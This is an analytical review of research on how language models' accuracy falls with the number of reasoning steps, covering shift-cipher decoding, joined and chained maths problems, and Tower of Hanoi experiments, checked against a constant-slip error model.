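When the prompt contained only an explanation of the cipher and one decoded example, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts. *Embers of Autoregression* reports that GPT-4 decoded 82% of whole sentences at a shift of 1, 2% at a shift of 2, 76% at a shift of 3, at least 50% at a shift of 13, and below 3% at all other shifts. If the errors at a shift of 1 were slips that occurred at a constant rate per step, we'd expect 67% at a shift of 2 and 55% at a shift of 3 (own calculation).

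GPT-4 also made different kinds of errors at different shifts. At a shift of 13, its output was on average 3.4 single-character edits away from the correct sentence. At a shift of 10, the average was 68.4 edits, and the outputs included famous quotations, such as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Someone who knew the procedure and occasionally miscounted would get most of the letters right, so GPT-4 without written working seems to have had no usable procedure for a shift of 10.

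Prabhakar and colleagues then asked for a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. They compared three forms:

- With the letter prompt, GPT-4 decoded one letter per line. Its average accuracy rose to 32%.
- With the arithmetic prompt, it turned each letter into a number, subtracted the shift and turned the result back into a letter, using a table of letter positions. It did better than with the letter prompt.
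- With the number prompt, it did the same subtraction on sequences of numbers, with no letters involved. It was nearly perfect at all shifts, and its rare failures came mostly from unfinished working.

GPT-4 could therefore do the arithmetic reliably, but it decoded letters less accurately. It also relied on writing the letters down. When the researchers told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead, accuracy fell to roughly the level without a chain of thought. Mistakes in the worked example made little difference, even when the example used a shift of 14 and the prompt described a shift of 13. GPT-4 seems to have copied the example's format while using a method it learned in training.

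### Counting in both directions

With the letter prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift increased from 1 to 12, peaked at 13, and rose again from 20 to 25. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends. If a model only counted backwards, a shift of 25 would be the hardest, so the rising accuracy at large shifts rules this out.

Prabhakar and colleagues call their explanation noisy reasoning. To decode each letter, the model carries out min(k, 26 − k) operations internally, and each has some chance of going wrong. They tested this by fitting a logistic regression to GPT-4's results. If P is the probability of a correct answer, the regression has the form

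ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁ × (log probability of the encoded input) + b₂ × (log probability of the answer) + b₃ × (frequency of the shift in C4) + b₄ × k + b₅ × min(k, 26 − k).

They found highly significant effects for the answer's probability, the frequency of the shift, k and min(k, 26 − k).

This supports the idea that accuracy depends on the shorter distance, but it doesn't test for geometric decay. The constant-slip model makes ln P proportional to the number of steps, whereas the regression makes the log odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), change linearly with it. The two forms are close when accuracy is low and differ when it is high. The effect of k is also hard to explain if the model only counts steps in the shorter direction. Shifts of 5 and 21 are both five places from the original letter, so k should make no difference once the regression includes the shorter distance.

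Nobody has observed the internal steps, either. The model writes one line per letter whatever the shift, and Prabhakar and colleagues infer the steps from how accuracy varies with the shift. GPT-4 might instead directly recall, for example, which letter comes four places before another, and recall nearby pairs more reliably than distant ones. Accuracy would then fall with distance even though each letter took a single operation.

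The researchers ran each problem once at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. The errors described as "noise" may look random across words, but rerunning a problem would mostly reproduce the same error, so a majority vote over several runs wouldn't remove it.

Some of the errors come from moving a letter the right distance in the wrong direction. For shifts of 20 to 23, Prabhakar and colleagues worked out how far GPT-4 had moved each letter, and the results clustered at the correct shift and at 26 minus that shift. With a shift of 23, for example, the model would sometimes turn p into m instead of s. The wrong letter is predictable, as with a bug, but the model doesn't make the mistake every time. There is also no obvious reason why the chance of choosing the wrong direction should grow with the size of the shift.

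### The peak at a shift of 13

GPT-4 was most accurate at a shift of 13, even though that shift requires the most steps when they can be counted in either direction through the alphabet. The table gives its results at shifts of 4 and 13 for the most and least likely groups of words, with 100 words in each row. "Letters" refers to the letters GPT-4 wrote in its chain of thought.

| Shift and words | Final answer right | All letters right | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong |
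|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, likely | 53 | 26 | 34 | 7 |
| 4, unlikely | 8 | 21 | 1 | 14 |
| 13, likely | 70 | 16 | 55 | 1 |
| 13, unlikely | 26 | 16 | 19 | 9 |

If the slip rate per step were constant, an accuracy of 53% at a shift of 4 would fall to 13% at a shift of 13, and an accuracy of 8% would fall to 0.03% (own calculation). GPT-4 instead scored 70% and 26% at a shift of 13. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute this peak to memorization, since 13 is by far the most common shift online.

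The peak at 13 could also arise because the alphabet has 26 letters, so moving a letter forward or backward by 13 gives the same result. A model that confuses the two directions would still get the right letter. The regression doesn't separate this advantage from familiarity, because the frequency variable is also highest at 13. But if the advantage caused the peak, GPT-4 should have written more correct letters at 13 than at 4. For likely words, its fully correct sets fell from 26 at 4 to 16 at 13, while its final answers improved from 53 to 70.

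The peak therefore comes mainly from answers that don't depend on the written letters. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at a shift of 13, GPT-4 can either assemble the letters it has written or go straight from the encoded word to the original, as it learned to do in training. At a shift of 4, it may only be able to assemble the letters. The results without a chain of thought are also evidence for familiarity, since confusion about direction can't explain why a shift of 3 was so much easier than a shift of 2.

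Even the written letters don't follow the constant-slip curve. The curve predicts about 1% at a shift of 13 (own calculation), based on the 26% and 21% at a shift of 4, but the observed figure is 16%. Familiarity with the shift of 13 could explain this gap, and so could the fact that shifting 13 places in either direction gives the same letter, which rules out direction errors.

### Likely and unlikely answers at the same shift

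At a shift of 4, likely and unlikely words require the same number of steps, but GPT-4 decoded 53% of the likely words and only 8% of the unlikely ones. The constant-slip model cannot fit both results with a single error rate p, which would have to be 2.2% per step for likely words and 8.6% for unlikely ones (own calculation).

Most of the difference in accuracy between likely and unlikely words arises after GPT-4 has written out the letters. It got all the letters right for 26 likely words and 21 unlikely ones, a gap that could easily be chance with 100 words in each group. But when some letters were wrong, it still reached the right answer for 34 of 74 likely words, compared with 1 of 79 unlikely words. When all the letters were right, it gave a wrong answer for 7 of 26 likely words and 14 of 21 unlikely ones. GPT-4 seems to have pulled its answers towards probable words, which corrected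 errors when the right answer was a real word and introduced them when it was nonsense.

Prabhakar and colleagues write that GPT-4's final answers were generally less accurate than its written letters. In the table, the final answers were less accurate only for unlikely words at a shift of 4, and were more accurate in the other three rows.

An example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) shows the pull toward familiar words in GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The text "udnler coptzh", encoded with a shift of 3, decodes to the nonsense "rakibo zlmqwe" (own decoding). GPT-4o described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe", replacing the first string with an English word. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that, across several kinds of cipher, models generally decoded text with familiar language patterns better than text without them.

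The same effect appears when GPT-4 decodes whole sentences without a chain of thought. In *Embers of Autoregression*, it decoded 51% of probable sentences at a shift of 13 but only 13% of improbable ones. When the researchers changed one word to make a sentence odd, GPT-4 often changed it back, for example decoding "of their owl" as "of their own".

### Thinking models and other later systems

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the sentence tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It was about equally accurate on shifts of 12 and 13 when the sentences were probable, but did better on 13 when they were less probable. It also produced far more hidden reasoning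 for a shift of 12, even where its accuracy hardly differed. The familiarity of the shift and the probability of the answer therefore still mattered, but two neighbouring shifts can't show whether accuracy recovers at large shifts.

In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on the likely words from Prabhakar and colleagues, with 25 words at each shift. With a simple chain-of-thought prompt, Llama 3.1 405B averaged 44%, while GPT-4o and the thinking model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking both averaged 80%. OpenAI's o3-mini, another thinking model, scored between 94% and 98%, depending on the reasoning effort requested. With a different prompt, o3-mini's score at the highest effort fell to 25%, mainly because the model put its answers in the wrong format, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model decoded the words incorrectly.

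At 98%, o3-mini's accuracy is too high for this test to show the shape of its accuracy curve. If its ten errors in 625 problems were slips at a constant rate per step, it would slip about once every 3,000 steps. Its accuracy would then be almost 100% at a shift of 1 and 97% at a shift of 13 (own calculation), a difference too small to detect with 25 words per shift.

Some of the weaker models' errors look more like bugs. At a shift of 10, GPT-4o often put s and t in the wrong positions in the alphabet. Chen and colleagues report this only for that shift, where results were also unusually sensitive to the prompt's wording. GPT-4o therefore probably didn't misplace the two letters in general.

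Llama 3.1 405B improved from 44% to 61% when it first wrote itself general instructions from three example questions. The larger models gained most at uncommon shifts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the instructions helped with letters that wrap round the end of the alphabet, like the b that becomes y in "vwdb".

A model that always failed on letters that wrap around the alphabet would produce much the same curve as a model that miscounts. If all letters were equally common, 31% of seven-letter words would need no wrapping at a shift of 4, but only 1% at a shift of 12 (own calculation). At a shift of 22, the figure would return to 31% if the model took the shorter route of 4 steps in the other direction. Accuracy would therefore fall and then recover even with no random slips. Comparing words that wrap with words that don't, at the same shift, would show which explanation is right.

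## Joined problems and the product rule

The tests so far depend on counting steps, and the right count is often debatable. A simpler test, which needs no step count, is to measure a model's accuracy on two problems separately, then put both in one prompt and mark the pair correct only if both answers are right. Suppose the model solves the first problem 90% of the time and the second 80%. If its errors on the two are unrelated, and joining them makes neither harder, it should solve the pair 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time.

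The constant-slip model implies this product rule, because p^a × p^b = p^(a+b). But the rule also holds if the error rate differs from step to step, and it can hold for a language model with bugs. If one bug causes errors on 10% of the first problems and another causes errors on 20% of the second, the model still gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of randomly joined pairs right. The test detects whether the parts affect each other, so passing it doesn't rule out a faulty procedure.

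A joint accuracy above 72% would mean that the model tends to solve both problems in the same runs, or that working on one helps with the other. A joint accuracy below 72% would mean that failures tend to fall on different runs, or that joining the problems makes at least one of them harder. If the model still solves the first problem 90% of the time and the second 80%, joint accuracy must be between 70% and 80%, however the errors are correlated (own calculation). A result of 50% would therefore mean that the model does worse on at least one problem when they are joined. Correlation alone can lower joint accuracy below the product by at most (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the separate accuracies.

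### The accuracy law

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, propose the product rule as a property of an ideal thinking model. They define a question's complexity κ as the smallest number of elementary steps in which a fixed Turing machine, an idealized computer, can solve it. Their accuracy law is

A = exp(−λκ),

where λ is a constant for each model. Log accuracy is then proportional to −κ, as in the constant-slip model with λ = −ln p.

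κ is impractical to compute for most questions, so they test two properties that together imply the law if there are enough independent questions to join. Monotonicity means accuracy never rises as complexity increases, so equally complex questions must have equal accuracy. Compositionality is the product rule for independent questions. Joining m independent questions of complexity u gives a question of complexity mu, with accuracy A(u)^m. Log accuracy is therefore proportional to complexity.

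To test monotonicity, the researchers wrote 40 questions in mathematics, science, language and code, each in 30 versions that apply an update rule from 1 to 30 times. In one question, the solver walks through a grid of letters, moving right from a vowel and down from a consonant, and rotates a row or column after each move. To test the product rule, they joined problems from MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, into 250 pairs, each combining two different subjects. Each of ten open-weight models answered every question eight times.

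The table gives the rank correlation between the number of updates and log accuracy, which is −1 if accuracy falls with every increase in updates. It also gives the deviation from the product rule, which is the total absolute difference between measured and predicted log accuracy, divided by the total absolute predicted log accuracy. A deviation of zero means perfect agreement. The DeepSeek-R1 models in the table are smaller models trained on the output of the original DeepSeek-R1.

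| Model | Correlation with number of updates | Deviation from product rule |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | −0.87 | 2.37 |
| Thinkless-1.5B | −0.96 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4-mini | −0.95 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | −0.98 | 1.17 |
| AdaptThink-7B | −0.97 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | −0.95 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | −0.98 | 1.31 |
| Nemotron-14B | −0.91 | 1.19 |
| Sky-T1-32B | −0.96 | 1.90 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.97 | 1.49 |

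All ten models became less accurate as the number of updates grew. The experiment controls the number of steps, but the rank correlations don't test the law's exponential form. A rank correlation measures only how consistently accuracy falls, so geometric decay and a sudden drop can both give −1.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the deviations that the models lack compositionality. Eight samples give only a rough estimate of accuracy, so the scores are hard to interpret. If every pair had true accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 and obeyed the product rule exactly, sampling noise alone would produce a deviation of about 0.7 (own calculation). The three lowest scores in the table are close to 0.7.

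The measure also doesn't show whether joint accuracy was above or below the prediction. For the same pair, a deviation of 1 could mean a joint accuracy of either 52% or 100%. Scores above 1 must include some pairs that fell short of the prediction, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but noise can contribute to those shortfalls too.

On one pair of problems, one about counting and one about polynomials, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B solved each in every sample when they were separate, but solved both in only 25% of samples when they were joined. It wrote an average of about 5,700 tokens for the two separate problems and 730 for the joined one. It seems to have cut its working short on the joined problem. A missing procedure doesn't explain the drop, because the model evidently could solve both.

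The researchers then fine-tuned the model on correct solutions chosen so that the joint solution was about as long as the separate ones combined. Joint accuracy on this pair rose to 87.5%, and the model's overall deviation from the product rule fell from 2.37 to 0.69. The training also included joined questions, so practice with the format may have contributed.

### Chained grade-school problems

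The problems in each MATH500 pair are unrelated, but in most multi-step tasks each step needs an earlier result. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) chained pairs of questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, so that the second question needs the answer to the first. In the first question of one pair, a third of the world's 27 unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. The number of female Scottish unicorns, 6, becomes X in the second question. There, Zack's locker is half as big as Timothy's, and Peter's is a quarter as big as Zack's and measures X cubic inches. Timothy's locker is therefore 48 cubic inches.

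They measured accuracy on the first questions (S₁), on the second questions with the right number already filled in (S₂), and on 1,200 chained pairs. The reasoning gap is the chained accuracy minus S₁ × S₂, and it was negative for most models. In four model families, the cheaper model's gap was 2 to 12 times as large as the more expensive one's, although the cheaper model scored about the same or only slightly lower on single questions. GPT-4o mini, for example, nearly matched GPT-4o on the original questions but had a much larger gap. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-IT, a small model specialized in mathematics, solved fewer than 60% of the chained pairs, although it scores above 80% on harder high-school competition problems.

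Correlated difficulty can't explain a large gap in an accurate model. If a model scores 90% on both sets of single questions, the product is 81%, and correlation can lower accuracy on the joined problems only to 80% (own calculation).

By the chain rule, accuracy on the pairs is the chance of getting the first question right times the chance of getting the second right after a correct first answer. Hosseini and colleagues measured both. Several models did worse on the first question merely because another followed it, overlooking details such as a calculation required by the words "per month". Even after a correct first answer, some models did worse on the second question than when it stood alone. This drop was small when the second question didn't depend on the first, so having to use the first answer seems to have caused most of the difficulty.

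They attribute the gap to distraction and weak reasoning on the second question, and suggest that some models are too specialized in the GSM8K format. When they fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K solutions, accuracy on chained pairs rose for the first 100 training steps but had fallen by step 400, while accuracy on single questions kept rising.

Another possible explanation is that using X is an extra step, which neither S₁ nor S₂ includes. If the model uses X correctly with probability s, the expected accuracy is S₁ × S₂ × s, even if slips are independent. Writing Python code, in which the program passes X from one function to the next, helped smaller models most. But code also improved their accuracy on single questions, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the extra step. Hosseini and colleagues sampled one answer per question at temperature 0, so we can't tell whether the overlooked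 details are random slips or recurring errors.

### Success in any of several attempts

The product rule applies to single attempts. Many studies instead report the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds, and the rule fails for this measure even when errors are independent. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that solves each of two problems half the time. With two attempts at each problem separately, it solves both with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. With two attempts at the joined problem, a single attempt has to get both right, so the probability is only 1 − (1 − 0.25)² = 0.44.

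This makes *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) harder to interpret. The paper divided 354 mathematics problems into intermediate results and counted a result as solved if any of eight attempts was right. The six models, which included DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-20b, solved every intermediate result separately but failed the whole problem in 33% to 48% of cases. Removing suspected grading errors lowered the range to 24% to 37%.

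These failures occurred even when the prompt listed the intermediate results and their answers, so the number of attempts can't be the whole explanation. But Wang and colleagues never tested the final step separately, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. A model that couldn't do this step would therefore appear to have solved every part and failed only to combine them. They also chose problems that an earlier Qwen model had failed despite solving the parts, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary problems.

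Liu and colleagues also report joint accuracies on the 250 MATH500 pairs that Zhang and colleagues used. They took the figures for single attempts by the four DeepSeek-R1 models from Zhang and colleagues, and these range from 2% to 13%. The 1.5B, 7B and 8B models solve 72% to 87% of individual MATH500 problems, so the product rule gives joint accuracies of 51% to 75% for those three (own calculation).

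Much of this apparent gap may come from the test conditions. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the four DeepSeek models solved the second problem of a pair 36% of the time on average when the prompt contained nothing else, even with several attempts. This rose to 57% when the prompt also included the first problem's answer and an instruction to think step by step. The first answer was mathematically irrelevant to the second problem, so the wording of the prompt probably mattered a great deal. The checker also required exact text matches for non-numerical answers, and a joint run had to fit two solutions into the token limit for one.

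### Repeated attempts at arithmetic

Liu and colleagues also tested eight models on arithmetic. That experiment is more useful here as a test of whether problems of the same size are equally hard. They set 50 addition or multiplication problems at each length from one to ten digits, in base 10 and base 7, and sampled 32 complete answers to each problem. If a model solves every problem of a given size with the same probability a, then by the product rule, applied to failures, the share still unsolved after R independent attempts should be (1 − a)^R.

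DeepSeek-R1-1.5B solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on the first attempt. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 93% within 32 attempts (own calculation), and it solved 98%. DeepSeek-R1-14B solved 14% of six-digit base-7 multiplications on the first attempt. The same calculation gives 99% within 32 attempts, but it solved 84%. Some of those multiplications may have been much harder than others, although a first-attempt rate based on 50 answers is uncertain. For eight-digit multiplication, the share of problems left unsolved levelled off after 8 to 16 attempts for several models. If the problems were equally hard, that share would keep shrinking by the same factor with each attempt.

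Counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds can also make a steady decline in accuracy look like a sudden collapse. DeepSeek-R1-7B left 6% of three-digit base-7 multiplications unsolved and 74% of four-digit ones. If all problems of the same size are equally hard, these figures correspond to 8.4% and 0.9% accuracy per attempt. With one step per digit product, the constant-slip model predicts 1.2% for four digits (own calculations), so the drop is compatible with geometric decay. Liu and colleagues caution that the number of digits isn't a count of reasoning steps, and DeepSeek-R1-7B may not have used the school method of multiplication.

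### Averages over unequal problems

Unequal difficulty can break the product rule when we multiply averages. If a and b are the accuracies on the two problems in a pair, and errors are independent within every pair, then

average of ab = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b.

The covariance is positive if hard problems tend to go with hard ones and negative if they tend to go with easy ones.

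Suppose a model always solves easy problems and solves hard ones 60% of the time, and that half the problems in each position are easy. Average accuracy is 80% in both positions, so the product is 64%. If we join easy problems with easy ones and hard with hard, the model solves all of the easy pairs and 36% of the hard pairs, or 68% overall. If every pair contains one easy and one hard problem, it solves 60%. Random pairing gives 64% on average (own calculations). The model's errors are independent in all three cases, so the results differ only because of the pairing.

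Steps within one problem are often similarly difficult, like the problems in each matched pair, so mixing easy and hard problems flattens an accuracy curve. Averaging over models of unequal skill also flattens it.

To avoid this, we can calculate the predicted product for each pair before averaging, as Zhang and colleagues do. For a curve over many lengths, we can average the log accuracies of individual problem types instead of taking the log of their average accuracy. If each type follows its own geometric curve, the averaged logs still form a straight line. This requires enough samples for every type to have some correct answers at every length, because the log of zero is undefined and dropping the types with no correct answers would leave only the easier ones.

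## Tower of Hanoi, where each added disk doubles the moves

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, the largest at the bottom. The solver has to bring the whole stack to the third peg, moving one disk at a time from the top of a peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Here a step is one disk move.

To move n disks, the solver moves the upper n − 1 disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, then the n − 1 disks on top of it. The smallest number of moves is M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, five take 31 and ten take 1,023.

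A solver following the shortest solution can pick each move from the current position and the previous move, without planning ahead. Every other move takes the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't move the smallest disk.

### Counting in disks and counting in moves

Under the constant-slip model, accuracy at n disks is A(n) = p^(2^n − 1). Adding one disk squares the accuracy and multiplies the result by p, so A(n + 1) = p × A(n)². The table shows the effect at two slip rates (own calculations).

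| Disks | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

In the column for p = 0.99, accuracy falls sharply as disks are added, from fairly high at five disks to almost zero at nine, although the decay per move is geometric. Making slips ten times rarer shifts the drop by about 3.3 disks but leaves it just as steep. A sudden drop as disks are added is therefore not evidence of a threshold in the model's ability.

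The constant-slip model limits how suddenly accuracy can fall. For any small slip rate, the drop from 90% to 1% takes about five and a half extra disks (own calculation), so a constant slip rate can't explain a faster fall.

### The collapse at seven or eight disks

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave the puzzle to thinking models from early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings. They also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and DeepSeek-V3, the non-thinking counterpart of DeepSeek-R1. They took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. The model had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. Any legal sequence that reached the goal counted as correct, even if it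 was longer than necessary.

Accuracy declined as disks were added and then fell to near zero. The thinking models' accuracy started to collapse at seven or eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models don't develop problem-solving abilities that generalize beyond a certain complexity.

The numbers given in the text for DeepSeek-R1 look much like geometric decay. It solved 18.2% of its eight-disk runs and collapsed at nine disks. (No whole number of successes out of 25 gives 18.2%, so the sample was probably a different size after badly formatted answers were removed.) An accuracy of 18.2% over 255 moves corresponds to p = 0.9933, for which the constant-slip model predicts 3% accuracy at nine disks. At 3%, 25 runs would contain no successes more than 40% of the time (own calculations).

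The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking are harder to reconcile with a constant slip rate. Its accuracy was nearly perfect at five disks and near zero from eight disks on, a sharp drop whether plotted against disks or moves. If "nearly perfect" means 24 correct runs out of 25, the constant-slip model predicts 71% at eight disks. Accuracy at five disks would have to be about 76% for the prediction at eight to be as low as 10% (own calculations).

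The models wrote more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, but near the collapse they began to write fewer, although most runs were well below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that thinks less about each move would probably get more moves wrong, so p may have fallen at the same sizes where accuracy collapsed.

A bug in how a model solves this puzzle could produce a different accuracy curve. The worked example in the prompt has three disks and starts by moving the smallest disk to the third peg, which is right for any odd number of disks. For an even number, the smallest disk has to go to the middle peg first. A model that copied the example's first move and then followed the procedure perfectly would move the whole tower to the wrong peg with an even number of disks, so its accuracy would alternate between 100% and zero as disks were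 added. Shojaee and colleagues report a progressive decline instead, which rules out this bug as the main cause but does not rule out subtler bugs.

### Where the first wrong move comes

With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 (Shojaee and colleagues give both figures). With ten disks, it came within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves.

Under the constant-slip model, the first error has the same distribution at every puzzle size, because the number of moves remaining doesn't affect the next one. The averages differ only when failed runs alone are counted, because a short puzzle ends before a slip at move 60, for example, could happen. With p = 0.99, the average first error among failed runs comes at move 15 for five disks, 51 for seven, 79 for eight and 100 for ten (own calculation). Occasional slips would therefore produce an average first error about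 a tenth of the way through a thousand-move solution.

Shojaee and colleagues noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten, and took this as a sign that it applies its strategy inconsistently. Such a difference between single runs would be weak evidence, since at a constant slip rate of 1% per move, 39% of runs fail by move 50 and 37% get past move 100. A difference between averages over 25 failed runs would be stronger evidence, because chance would typically shift each average by only about a fifth (own calculations).

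The early errors at eight disks are harder to reconcile with a constant error rate. A first error around move 40 or 50 implies an error rate of 2% to 2.5% per move. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would solve only about half of its 31-move five-disk puzzles (own calculation), but it solved almost all of them. Either every move is more error-prone with eight disks, or errors become more frequent after about the first 30 moves. The share of eight-disk runs that go wrong within 31 moves would distinguish between these explanations.

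DeepSeek-R1's success rate at eight disks is also hard to reconcile with such early errors. If it made errors at the constant rate implied by 18.2% accuracy, the first error in its failed runs would come at move 93 on average (own calculation). If its failures typically came at move 40 or 50, like the others, then some of its runs were probably more error-prone than others, with some failing early and others reaching the end.

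The simulator also flags only moves that break the rules, so its count isn't quite the one the constant-slip model needs. Moving the smallest disk to the wrong peg is always legal, so a run may have left the shortest solution some moves before its recorded error, and may even have returned to it.

### Supplying the algorithm, and the contrast with River Crossing

Shojaee and colleagues then added pseudocode for the recursive solution to the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy didn't improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks. They found this surprising, since working out a solution should take more computation than following one.

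The result is less surprising if the models already knew the algorithm. Supplying a known procedure wouldn't reduce random slips, just as telling a person how to add doesn't stop them from miscopying a digit. The result counts against a missing strategy as the cause of the collapse, but it doesn't rule out a faulty way of executing the strategy, such as losing track of which nested call is in progress.

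To check that the finding didn't depend on a famous algorithm, they repeated the test on Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides on a line. Supplying the algorithm again made no difference. But the supplied algorithm was a backtracking search, which tries every possible move and undoes those that don't lead to a solution. The solver still has to find the solution, so the test provides little evidence about how well models follow a known sequence of steps.

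Their comparison of puzzles is more informative. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. With three pairs, the solution takes 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, typically by move 4. The same model handled five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly.

A single slip rate can't explain the results on both Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. At the rate implied by 24 correct five-disk runs out of 25, an 11-move River Crossing solution would succeed 99% of the time. To fail around move 4 on average, the model would have to get roughly one crossing in four wrong (own calculations). Errors that frequent suggest that it lacked a method for choosing crossings. Shojaee and colleagues print a thinking trace from a two-pair puzzle that includes a false report of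 a broken rule. They suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more pairs are rare on the web, so the models' training data included few examples.

Each move in River Crossing also takes more work. The solver must choose among several possible boatloads and check the rule on both banks, while in the Tower of Hanoi the next move is always determined. Move count can predict accuracy within a puzzle, where the moves are alike, but there is no reason to expect it to do so across puzzles.

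### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

Lawsen (2025) quickly replied to the paper in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, arguing that the experiments measured how much the models would write rather than how well they could reason.

One of Lawsen's objections was that the move lists for larger puzzles exceed the models' token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, the final list takes some 41,000 tokens for twelve disks and 82,000 for thirteen (own calculation from Lawsen's figure), so a limit of 64,000 rules out anything above twelve. An earlier version of the comment put the maximum at six or seven disks because it assumed that the models wrote out the whole list again at every step. Lawsen withdrew that assumption and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the token limit is reached. The list for eight disks takes only about 4% of the 64,000 tokens.

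Lawsen's fallback argument was that models stop early by choice. In a replication posted on Twitter, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". A grader that only accepts complete lists would fail such an answer even if every move in it was right. Stopping early may well explain some failures on the largest puzzles, but it can't explain an illegal move around move 40 of 255. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up study of the same two puzzles, also describes the failures beyond about eight disks as broken rules, repeated positions and invalid sequences, which aren't signs of a correct list cut short.

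In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues made the same point about early errors and dropped puzzles with more than twelve disks.

Lawsen was right about part of the River Crossing data. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the original study marked every answer to it as wrong. Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes but replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, where a solution exists, so the contrast with Hanoi still holds.

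Lawsen also asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable figure. The program is about the same length for 3 disks as for 15, so slips have hardly any chance to accumulate while the model writes it. Shojaee and colleagues objected that standard solutions like this are probably in the training data. Neither side disputes that the models can state the recursive algorithm, but they disagree about whether failing to carry it out for hundreds of moves is a failure of reasoning, which depends partly on how one defines reasoning.

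Lawsen also considered the constant-slip formula, counting each token as a step. At 99.99% accuracy per token, a 10,000-token answer would be flawless at most 37% of the time. Lawsen rejected this kind of argument because it assumes that models can't adapt to their own limits. Counting tokens instead of moves doesn't by itself change the shape of the curve. At 10 tokens per move, for example, 99.9% accuracy per token is equivalent to about 99% per move.

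Some critics blamed the collapse on random token sampling, so Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0. Its accuracy still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine, and they concluded that random sampling wasn't the main cause.

The test is weaker than it looks because the standard puzzle has only one instance per size, and reruns at temperature 0 give practically the same answer. Accuracy at each size is therefore close to either 0% or 100%, so the curve must drop abruptly somewhere, whatever causes the errors. A model that succeeds 18% of the time with random sampling would most likely fail in any single run, including one at temperature 0. Temperature 0 also doesn't remove slips, because the model's most probable token can be wrong.

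### Ten disks and a chosen number of moves

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) varied the number of moves while keeping the number of disks at ten, by asking for only the first 30 moves, for example, or the first 100. They also labeled the disks randomly, so that a memorized solution wouldn't help and each number of moves had many different instances. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with thinking enabled, and usually took 200 samples for each number of moves.

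The prompt supplied a rule that determines every move. When the move's number is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counted from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Each disk travels round the pegs in a fixed direction, which alternates from one size to the next. The rule requires no search or recursion.

Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. Raju and Netrapalli report that a constant, independent error rate fits their data poorly. They fit their own two-parameter formula, which assumes that small errors build up over the context. The table shows their fitted curve for Gemini 2.5 Pro on this task beside a constant-slip curve that reaches 50% accuracy at the same point (own calculations from the fitted parameters).

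| Moves requested | Fitted curve, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Constant slip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | almost 100% | 81% |
| 80 | 90% | 65% |
| 130 | 50% | 50% |
| 260 | 10% | 25% |

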